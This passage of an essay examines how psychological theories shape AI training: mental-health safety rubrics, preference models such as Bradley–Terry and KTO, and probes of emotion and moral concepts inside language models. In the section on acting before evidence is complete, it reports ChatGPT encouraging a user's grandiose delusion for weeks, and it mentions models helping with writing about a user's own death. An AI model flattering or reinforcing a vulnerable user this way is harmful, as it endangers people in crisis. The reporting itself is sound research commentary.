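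Three psychiatrists are a small sample, but their disagreement doesn't seem unique to them. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

A more specific rubric produced much better agreement between raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an open rubric from the mental health company Spring Health. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. The rubric covers concrete behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or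 suicidal thoughts when needed.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, which probably helped them agree. The rubric's designers had also settled in advance some of the questions that divided Jafari's psychiatrists. VERA-MH counts reminders of an AI's limitations as best practice, so both psychiatrists would probably have rated a reply lower for omitting one, even while disagreeing about whether the rule was good. An alpha of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply VERA-MH consistently, but it doesn't measure whether following the rubric helps suicidal people.

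Bentley and colleagues also had language models apply the rubric. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.81). But the four models caught only 77 to 85% of the ratings of "high potential for harm". If a developer used the models' scores as a reward, some replies that clinicians consider dangerous would be rewarded too highly.

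### Psychosis as a category or a matter of degree

Psychosis is the best-established construct in OpenAI's taxonomies. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, defines disorders by lists of symptoms and minimum durations. A manic episode, for example, normally has to last at least a week. Even so, Jafari and colleagues note that when clinicians tested the current edition on real patients, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

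A chatbot has much less to go on than those clinicians. It can't see whether a user has slept or taken drugs, and it often can't tell how long the symptoms have lasted. OpenAI therefore refers only to "possible signs", which it estimates appear in 0.07% of users in a given week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, which would make this about 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that tests for something so rare may flag more healthy people than ill ones, and that the estimate could change greatly as the company revises its taxonomies.

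Some researchers want to replace diagnostic categories with dimensions. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) groups symptoms that tend to occur together and describes people by how strongly they show each group. It places odd beliefs and full delusions at different points on the same spectrum. The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a research framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health, starts from basic functions such as responding to threats and covers each at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour. It is not meant for diagnosing patients. Defenders of categories answer that doctors have to make yes-or-no treatment decisions, and that most evidence about treatments comes from trials that selected patients by diagnosis.

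The choice between categories and dimensions would change the labels for users near the boundary. Suppose one user suspects that colleagues laugh behind their back, a second is fairly sure that colleagues have hidden a microphone in the desk, and a third hears colleagues plotting through the bedroom wall every night. If annotators can only choose "psychosis" or "no psychosis", the second user gets either an ordinary reply or a full emergency response. With dimensions, annotators could separately rate how certain, distressed and impaired each user seems, and developers could train the model to become more cautious gradually.

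The developers would still need a cut-off for when the model should suggest emergency care. The dispute makes little difference in the clearest cases, because supporters of both approaches would tell the model not to confirm that the microphone exists.

Clinicians also record suicidal thoughts using established scales, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, but these scales are bad at predicting who will act on those thoughts. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment did only marginally better than chance. A rubric for whether a user has described a plan is therefore easier to justify than one for how likely the user is to carry it out.

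### Emotional reliance as a new construct

Emotional reliance has no comparable diagnostic tradition. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, which includes addiction and excessive delegation of thinking as well as emotional dependence. Researchers used the terms inconsistently, and their questionnaires often measured something other than what they had defined. People who depended emotionally on AI tended to be lonelier and more anxious about relationships. But most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether loneliness leads to dependence or results from it.

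Better questionnaires are appearing. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) developed a five-question scale with 5,855 participants. The answers formed a single factor, and the scale met tests of measurement invariance across sex and stage of schooling. These results support treating emotional dependence as a single thing that can be measured separately from time spent with a chatbot, but they don't establish which scores indicate harm. OpenAI's annotators judge conversations instead of asking users to fill in a questionnaire, and the company reports no comparison of the two methods.

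There is even less evidence on outcomes. In a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported in 2025, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so the trial can't establish that heavier use caused the loneliness.

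Applying OpenAI's definition also requires knowledge of the user's life. The sleepless user who wrote "You're the only one I can tell" would fit the definition if they had dropped several friends for the chatbot, but not if they had nobody else to tell.

The sample reply on emotional reliance reflects OpenAI's assumptions about a healthy social life. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. This is sensible advice for someone with friends who want to hear from them, but much less so for someone who lives with an abusive partner, because the people closest to them may not be giving them good things. The model then asks what makes talking to it easier. One clinician might see this question as a way to find out what the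 user isn't getting from other people, and another might see it as an invitation to keep chatting.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case for using imperfect constructs is strongest when someone may die. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A chatbot has to reply to such a user, and without a clinical rubric, its reply will depend on its other training, such as training to please people.

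Some mistakes are also worse than others. Suppose a designer considers a missed crisis 100 times as bad as an unnecessary question about safety, and assumes that asking would prevent the harm. The model should then ask whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. A designer can accept this argument without knowing whether depression is a category or a dimension.

Imperfect detectors can also be useful. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

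The argument from urgency is weaker for emotional reliance. An unnecessary suggestion to see friends could make a housebound person feel judged for using one of their few sources of company. Nobody has measured how often this happens or how much the suggestion helps others, so a designer can't say whether it is worse to make the suggestion needlessly or to omit it when it would help. OpenAI says it nonetheless added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, starting with GPT-5.1, which made a provisional definition a target for later models.

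Critics disagree about what is wrong with the current approach. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue that developers respond to the most visible and extreme harms after they occur and neglect slower ones, such as growing dependency or reassurance that helps people avoid what they fear. They propose a "clinical constitution" of written values, drawn from professional ethics and developed with clinicians and patients. They want it to allow a range of therapeutic approaches, which would leave some disagreements among Jafari's psychiatrists unresolved.

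Jafari and colleagues would keep clinicians' disagreements in the data. They suggest modelling each clinical approach separately, using it where it fits best, and referring cases to people when the approaches conflict. This avoids training a model on an average that no clinician supports, but somebody would still have to choose an approach for each user. A referral also takes time that a suicidal user may not have, so developers would need a minimum response that applies in every case.

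Raicu quotes Adler's complaint that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. Outsiders can examine VERA-MH's criteria line by line, but OpenAI's announcement only summarises the taxonomies behind its scores.

### Published criteria and outcomes in late 2026

OpenAI has since addressed part of the complaint about slower harms with "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In internal tests where risks emerged across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and a mistaken note about a user's state of mind could affect conversations that would otherwise seem ordinary. The system covers self-harm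 and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also publish results on HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark, and identifies 610 of the benchmark's conversations as relevant to mental health. Sharing OpenAI's criteria makes models easier to compare, but it also means that a questionable judgment about what counts as a good reply can influence several companies at once.

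Transluce defined 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts and, unusually, states that half are clinically validated and half are exploratory. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own death. Transluce calls this a grey area. Such writing might help some people express despair and others rehearse a plan.

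Recent evaluations of the models reached different conclusions. *K-Bench* (2026), which simulates high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns, found that current models can perform "remarkably well". A month later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two evaluations used different criteria, and a model that handles an adult's crisis well may still be unsuitable for a 14-year-old.

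All these tests score what the chatbot writes without tracking what happens to the user. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots in mental health but concluded that the frequency and effects of problems such as sycophancy remain unclear. To find out whether a taxonomy helps, researchers could randomly assign consenting users to models trained on different versions of it, with safeguards for emergencies, and ask weeks later about their symptoms and whether they had sought care. To study emotional reliance, they could also check whether users whom the model encouraged to see friends did so more often.

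## Preference data and theories of choice

OpenAI's taxonomies name the states of mind they cover, so a psychiatrist can object to them. Preference pairs also depend on psychology, though less obviously, because developers need a theory of how people choose before they can turn the pairs into a reward.

### From choices to a reward

The usual theory is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a reward, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

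P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They usually train a reward model to assign rewards based on the text, so that it can also score replies nobody has compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same theory of choice but adjusts the chatbot without a separate reward model.

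The theory makes four assumptions about raters:

- They judge replies on one scale, so warmth, accuracy and everything else add up to a single number.
- Their preferences have a consistent order. If two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, exactly 80% must prefer A to C.
- When they choose the reply with the lower reward, they do so through random error, which is more common when the rewards are close.
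- They are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter who made which choice.

The last assumption can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose half the raters always prefer the warm reply to the sleepless user, and half always prefer the one about calling the sister. The two replies get equal rewards, just as they would if every rater had chosen at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify the types of rater from pairwise choices alone. Developers need people to rank at least three replies to do that.

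### A cycle that disappears

Raters can also break the rule about consistent order as a group when none of them breaks it individually. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people and three replies. In the sleepless user's case, A could be the warm reply, B the one about the sister, and C a suggestion to see a doctor:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
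|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose raters prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. No set of rewards can reproduce this. For A to beat B two thirds of the time, A's reward must be about 0.69 higher than B's, and B's must be higher than C's by the same amount. A's reward would then be 1.39 higher than C's, so A should beat C 80% of the time, but it does so only 33% of the time. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, even though raters clearly prefer one reply in each.

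Equal rewards also leave the chatbot's behaviour unchanged if, as is usual, developers penalise it for drifting from its starting version. If it began by writing A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each, it would continue to do so. Yet in about 62% of comparisons, these raters would prefer the answer from a chatbot that always wrote C.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if those preferences contain no such cycle. Under mild assumptions, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible replies grows. But cycles may still be rare among the replies that matter. A cycle among three bad replies would do little harm, since the chatbot should avoid all of them.

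### Preference models without a single scale

Several recent methods can represent cycles. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers first train a model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, without giving each reply a reward. They then treat training as a game between two chatbots, won by the one whose reply people prefer. The solution is a mix of replies that no rival can beat more than half the time, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains. In the example, the chatbot would write A, B and C a third of the time each, which is also the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

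*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each reply by a set of coordinates instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, replies are points on a circle and the angle between two points determines which reply wins, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into an ordered part and a cyclic part. It points out that scoring several qualities separately doesn't solve the problem if developers then add the scores into a single reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also works from pairwise preferences without a single reward.

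A random mix is a fair compromise between three raters, but it's an odd way to answer the sleepless user, who may need to see a doctor but would get that suggestion only a third of the time. The game's solution can also leave out a minority, because if 60% of raters prefer one of two replies, the solution is to write that reply every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore proposes a method that aims for results in proportion to the sizes of the groups in the population.

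These methods do not assume a single scale or a consistent order, but they still treat each choice as a report of a preference the rater already had.

### Preferences formed while answering

Many psychologists doubt that people have preferences ready before they are asked. Slovic's paper *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. A book of the same name, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, collects research on this view.

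Their best-known evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where they offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named a selling price for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when setting a price, but focus more on the odds when choosing.

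The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this evidence of preference reversals. They tested 13 possible explanations, including the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbot replies seldom work under such conditions.

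In a later experiment with similar bets, only 10% of the reversals came from cyclic preferences, and the other 90% came from the difference between choosing and pricing. A preference model that allows cycles would therefore have explained only the 10%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar instability in two datasets of human feedback. One person rated the same exchange three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, though it consisted of a user saying "Hello" and the chatbot offering help. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. When two prompts in the harm dataset meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

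Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange very different scores. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters forming preferences on the spot. But they sorted the cases largely by content, putting greetings in the first group and controversial questions in the second, so the counts are weak evidence of what the raters were thinking.

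Removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases, because those raters had given lower harm scores on average. Part of this link between consistency and higher scores may be an artefact, since someone who rates almost every prompt at 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better chatbot.

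A defender of the standard approach can reply that statistical models already allow for noise, and that developers could estimate a separate error rate for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some cases, such as when a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, which a developer can reasonably treat as a weak preference. But they object to treating random answers about a greeting the same as answers that change with the wording, because a chatbot could learn the raters' sensitivity to wording as if it were a value.

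Another response is to change the raters' behaviour to fit the theory. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game in which each event had a known point value. The usual theory predicts that people prefer the clip that earns more points, while a rival theory predicts that they prefer the one with better decisions. Training people in either theory made their choices fit it closely, and rewording the question sometimes improved the fit.

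This is useful when the designer knows what the raters should be judging. In the game, the points gave people something definite to report. But a rater with no settled view about the sleepless user would learn to give the answers that the designer's theory predicts.

### Whether the theory has to be true

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as the basic measure of what people value. They first argue that people sometimes can't compare two options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Neither option seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because an extra $100 on one side wouldn't settle the choice. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish options that can't be compared from options that are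 equal. It gives equal rewards to two replies that are chosen equally often, so any slight improvement to one should make it the favourite.

Their second argument is that a preference doesn't show the reasons for it. A rater who chose the reply about the sister may have valued its honesty, or may have found the warm reply too long. The chatbot could learn to be brief when the rater wanted honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps, in which people judge the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide.

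"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Someone would still have to write the standards down, and psychiatrists' disagreements over clinical rubrics show how difficult that can be.

The best defence of Bradley–Terry is that it can be useful without accurately describing how people choose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it "a useful approximation" that often works well. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that rewards are useful because they are compact. A complete list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about a reply nobody had compared.

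This defence is convincing when raters agree. If nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, the correct answer will get a higher reward under almost any theory of choice. The defence is weaker for replies about grief or family quarrels, where raters disagree or are unsure, because the reward then depends much more on the theory's assumptions.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Some developers have tried to use a more realistic theory of choice. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which they based on the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional dollar matters less than the one before. Losses also matter more than gains of the same size, which is called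 loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 version puts typical values at:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Gaining $100 therefore has a value of about 57.5, and losing $100 a value of about −129.5.

KTO doesn't need pairs of replies. A rater only has to mark each reply as good or bad, and the method assigns it a value:

value of a good reply = λ_D × σ(β(r − z))

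value of a bad reply = λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is the logistic function. The quantity r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the chatbot is to write this reply than it was when training began, and z is a reference point based on how much its replies have changed overall. β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs weight good and bad replies.

Both λs are 1 by default. With β at 0.1, a good reply has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.73 ten units above it and 0.27 ten units below it, so the gain and the loss are both 0.23. Bad replies follow the mirror image of this curve, so the default settings have no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe them as "loss-neutral".

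| | Prospect theory | KTO with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| What has value | Money won or lost | A change in how likely the chatbot is to write a reply |
| Reference point | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of a loss compared with an equal gain | 2.25 | 1 |

The researchers also tried other weights, keeping the weight on bad replies at 1. These are the resulting scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

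| Weight on good replies | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A weight of 0.50 makes bad replies count twice as much as good ones. This setting is closest to the loss aversion in prospect theory, and it gave by far the worst reasoning score. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good replies 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which if anything reverses loss aversion. They suggest giving more weight to bad replies for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

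Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is named after two psychologists, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is not. In the KTO paper's analysis, however, DPO has a more loss-averse value function than KTO's default. Two units from DPO's reference point, a loss counts about 2.5 times as much as a gain. Yet the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) credits KTO with taking into account "the human nature of loss aversion".

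KTO worked well in the original experiments, matching or beating DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The two features it kept from prospect theory seem to have helped. Removing the reference point, for instance, lowered the mathematics score by 4 points. But the S-shaped curve may help for a reason unrelated to human psychology. It is almost flat at both ends, so training largely ignores examples very far from what the chatbot would write, some of which are probably mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, and also concede that a value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

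### The dispute over loss aversion

Psychologists also disagree about whether loss aversion exists as a general tendency. Gal and Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2017) that scientists still believe in it despite evidence to the contrary. Gal writes in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* (Scientific American) that price increases don't affect consumers more than price cuts do.

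Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, replied with five samples totalling 17,720 people and found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, even for small sums. Car buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss-averse about it, but no less loss-averse about comfort. Mrkva and colleagues take this as a sign that loss aversion arises partly when people construct their preferences, which they do more when they know less.

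The format of the questions may have inflated these results. Participants saw a series of coin tosses with the same prize and steadily growing losses, most of them smaller than the prize. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) repeated the task and found that only 23% of people accepted a toss with a small, equal gain and loss. When they put the losses in random order and spread them evenly above and below the prize, 51% accepted. They still found loss aversion for $100, but losses weighed 1.54 times as much as gains instead of 2.25 times.

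Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, produced loss aversion, loss neutrality and the opposite of loss aversion by changing the range of gains and losses that people saw. By contrast, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weighted losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains on average. This is good evidence that experiments usually find loss aversion, but averaging can't remove any bias from a question format that many of the studies share. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters. They found the expected patterns of diminishing sensitivity, but also that answers varied systematically with how the questions were asked.

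People are probably loss-averse about large sums, but no single weight on losses holds across situations. KTO's default settings include no loss aversion, so the dispute doesn't affect them. Developers would have nothing to remove if Gal and Rucker are right, and KTO's success with those settings isn't evidence for Mrkva and colleagues' view. When a method is named after a theory, its formula and settings are a better guide than its name to which parts of the theory it uses.

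### Training data from utility functions

Researchers can also use a theory of choice to generate training examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o without human ratings. They took two utility functions from economics, which assign a number to each outcome, and calculated the best move in simple games under each. They then trained the models on the resulting moves and reasoning.

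One version followed *homo economicus*, who cares only about their own payoff. The other followed *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists usually write this as

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same

where κ is the strength of the moral concern. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *Homo economicus* defects against a cooperator and takes the 5. With κ at 0.6, *homo moralis* values defecting at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 and cooperating at 3, and so cooperates.

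The theory is explicit here, unlike in most preference data. Lu and colleagues use the functions to specify how a model should behave, not to describe people, so evidence that real people aren't purely selfish doesn't count against this use. The training also affected decisions outside the games. Both versions of the model favoured self-driving cars that save the most lives, but the selfish one was less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk.

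In a simulation of two competing firms, the moral version set the lowest prices. When the prompt stressed competition, it priced well below the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that moral preferences may encourage competition, but the low prices don't follow from the formula. If both firms charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price, so a firm that chooses its price by considering what would happen if both charged it should charge more than a selfish one. The model may have learned a general idea of fairness, perhaps including fairness to customers, whom the formula leaves out.

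## What trained models take over from the theory

In each of the seven cases, a theory entered the training data by its own route and somebody checked the result in a different way:

| Case | Theory | Where it entered | Main dispute | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face images | Basic emotion theory | Label set | Whether a face shows what someone feels | People who saw only the picture |
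| Online comments | 27 emotions first found in reactions to videos | Label set | Whether readers can tell similar emotions apart in a short text | Raters who saw each comment without its thread |
| Simulated user | Mood as a single number | Reward | Whether the score rises when a person is helped | Mostly the simulator's own model, plus small panels of annotators |
| Chatbot characters | Big Five, Myers-Briggs | Labels, questionnaire answers, preference pairs | Whether a test made for people is valid for a model | Questionnaires from the same theory, plus 59 raters |
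| Right and wrong | Moral foundations theory | Labels, written explanations | How many moral concerns there are | Crowdworkers and a GPT model |
| Distress | Psychiatric categories, "emotional reliance" | Rubrics | Where illness or unhealthy attachment begins | Clinicians, automated graders, outside testers |
| Preference pairs | Bradley–Terry model | Reward | Whether people have settled preferences on one scale | Researchers who looked for contradictions in the ratings |

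Most of these checks concern the data or the model's answers, so they reveal little about how much the theory has influenced the model itself. A model may adopt a theory's vocabulary, organise its internal processing according to the theory, or behave differently because of it, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, a customer-service chatbot could learn to tag complaints as "anger" or "disappointment", process both internally as just negative, and send every customer the same apology.

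### Learning the words

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) distinguished the words models use for emotions from how models organise emotions internally. They gave 36,308 comments from GoEmotions, a Reddit dataset with labels for 27 emotions plus neutral, to seven open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. One comment, "Btw–I love your flair!", is labelled "love". When asked for the emotion, the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State", which is reasonable but isn't one of the dataset's labels.

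When the prompt didn't list the dataset's 28 labels, the models gave the dataset's label for only 8 to 16% of comments, and 19 to 49% of their answers matched none of the labels. When the prompt did list them, the six larger models gave the dataset's label for 21 to 27% of comments, and five of the six almost always answered with a listed label. The list mainly helped these six models produce an accepted answer, since the way they grouped the comments internally hardly changed.

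Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled comments influences a model much more than a list in a prompt does, and it might change the internal grouping too. But the result is a reason for caution about any test that scores a model only on its labels. A developer who saw accuracy rise from 16 to 25% might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to distinguish more emotions.

### What a probe can and cannot find

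To look inside a model, researchers record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. A small model may produce 2,048 of them per layer for each word or word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It usually calculates a weighted sum,

score = w₁ × activation₁ + … + w₂₀₄₈ × activation₂₀₄₈ + constant

and answers "yes, this text is about loyalty" if the score is above zero. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and texts about loyalty should lie further along it than other texts.

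The researcher supplies the categories, so a probe trained to find loyalty can't show that the model groups loyalty with obedience, or that it has a moral category the theory lacks. High accuracy means only that texts with the label differ consistently from texts without it, and the difference may be something other than loyalty.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that probes for six moral foundations all reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. So did probes for six other properties, including verb tense, grammaticality and whether a noun was singular or plural. A model that predicts text has to register all of these. Probes for the seven domains of morality as cooperation would probably have succeeded too, and their success would have been no better evidence for that theory than these results are for moral foundations theory.

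Small datasets make this problem worse. Each foundation probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training examples, so it could fit almost any labelling of those examples, even a random one. Only accuracy on new texts counts, and each foundation had just 16 of those. A perfect score on 16 texts is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

Researchers can reduce the theory's influence on their results by clustering the activations without labels. The computer groups texts with similar activations, and the researchers compare the groups with the theory's categories only afterwards. The theory still has some influence, because it usually guided the choice of texts.

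### Positive and negative come first

When Iyer and colleagues clustered the GoEmotions comments this way, the comments split most clearly into two groups in all seven models, largely matching positive and negative emotions. A comment's group correctly predicts whether it is positive or negative 78 to 84% of the time, with both kinds weighted equally.

The 28 clusters matched the dataset's 28 labels poorly. Adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, peaked between 0.17 and 0.21. But two comments with different labels from the same Ekman family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as two comments from different families. Anger and disgust also tended to cluster together, although the mapping puts them in separate families.

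Probes on the same activations recovered much more of the detail. Their F1 score was 0.36 to 0.40 on the 28 labels, and 0.62 to 0.65 when the labels were reduced to positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. The activations therefore contain the finer distinctions, but these have little effect on which comments lie close together.

Iyer and colleagues call this "overcompression", which assumes that the 28 GoEmotions labels are the right standard. A psychologist who thinks emotion is mainly valence and arousal might say that the models kept the right distinctions and the dataset had too many labels. Human raters also had trouble with some of the same labels, such as nervousness. The researchers accept that the mismatch they found is with GoEmotions, not with human psychology.

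The result also depends on the method. The activations were recorded after the model was asked to identify the emotion, and in the smallest model this request raised the match with the 28 labels from 0.11 to 0.17. About 35% of the comments were neutral and only 39 comments expressed grief, so the clusters mostly reflect the common labels. Another clustering method gave weaker and less consistent family groupings.

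### Two searches for moral foundations

Two studies from 2026 looked for moral foundations inside language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), first released in January and later expanded, covers seven pairs of models. Each pair has a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a model with further training as an assistant. Reblitz-Richardson's study, from August, covers three base models.

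| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, with 7 to 70 billion parameters | 3, with 1 to 7 billion parameters |
| Texts used to find each foundation | About 200 short scenarios, mostly written by a GPT model | 40 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, written by Claude |
| Separate direction for each foundation | Yes, including in all 7 base models | Yes, in all 3 models |
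| Split between individual and group foundations | Not found | Not found, in a very weak test |
| Most consistent pairing | Loyalty with authority | Care with sanctity |

Yu and colleagues found a direction for each foundation by averaging the activations for its scenarios and subtracting the average for other scenarios, such as harmless breaches of convention. They tested the directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled. In every base model, comments about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction than non-moral comments did, but the difference was modest. In the model with the clearest separation, a comment about a foundation scored higher than a non-moral one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers reported each result at the layer where the separation was greatest, which inflates the figures.

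The near-perfect accuracy in Reblitz-Richardson's study comes from an easier test, in which the new sentences were written the same way as the training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral sentences without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, with adjusted mutual information of 0.03 at best. This is the clearest example of the probe trap, since a trained probe can separate the foundations almost perfectly even though clustering barely detects them.

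Moral foundations theory also implies that care and fairness, its individual foundations, should resemble each other more than they resemble the group foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Reblitz-Richardson, who put liberty with the individual foundations, tested this by comparing the theory's split with every other way to divide six foundations into two groups of three. In the smallest model, the theory's split never ranked above fourth. The test could easily have missed a small effect, because there are only ten possible splits and even a first-place ranking would have given a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

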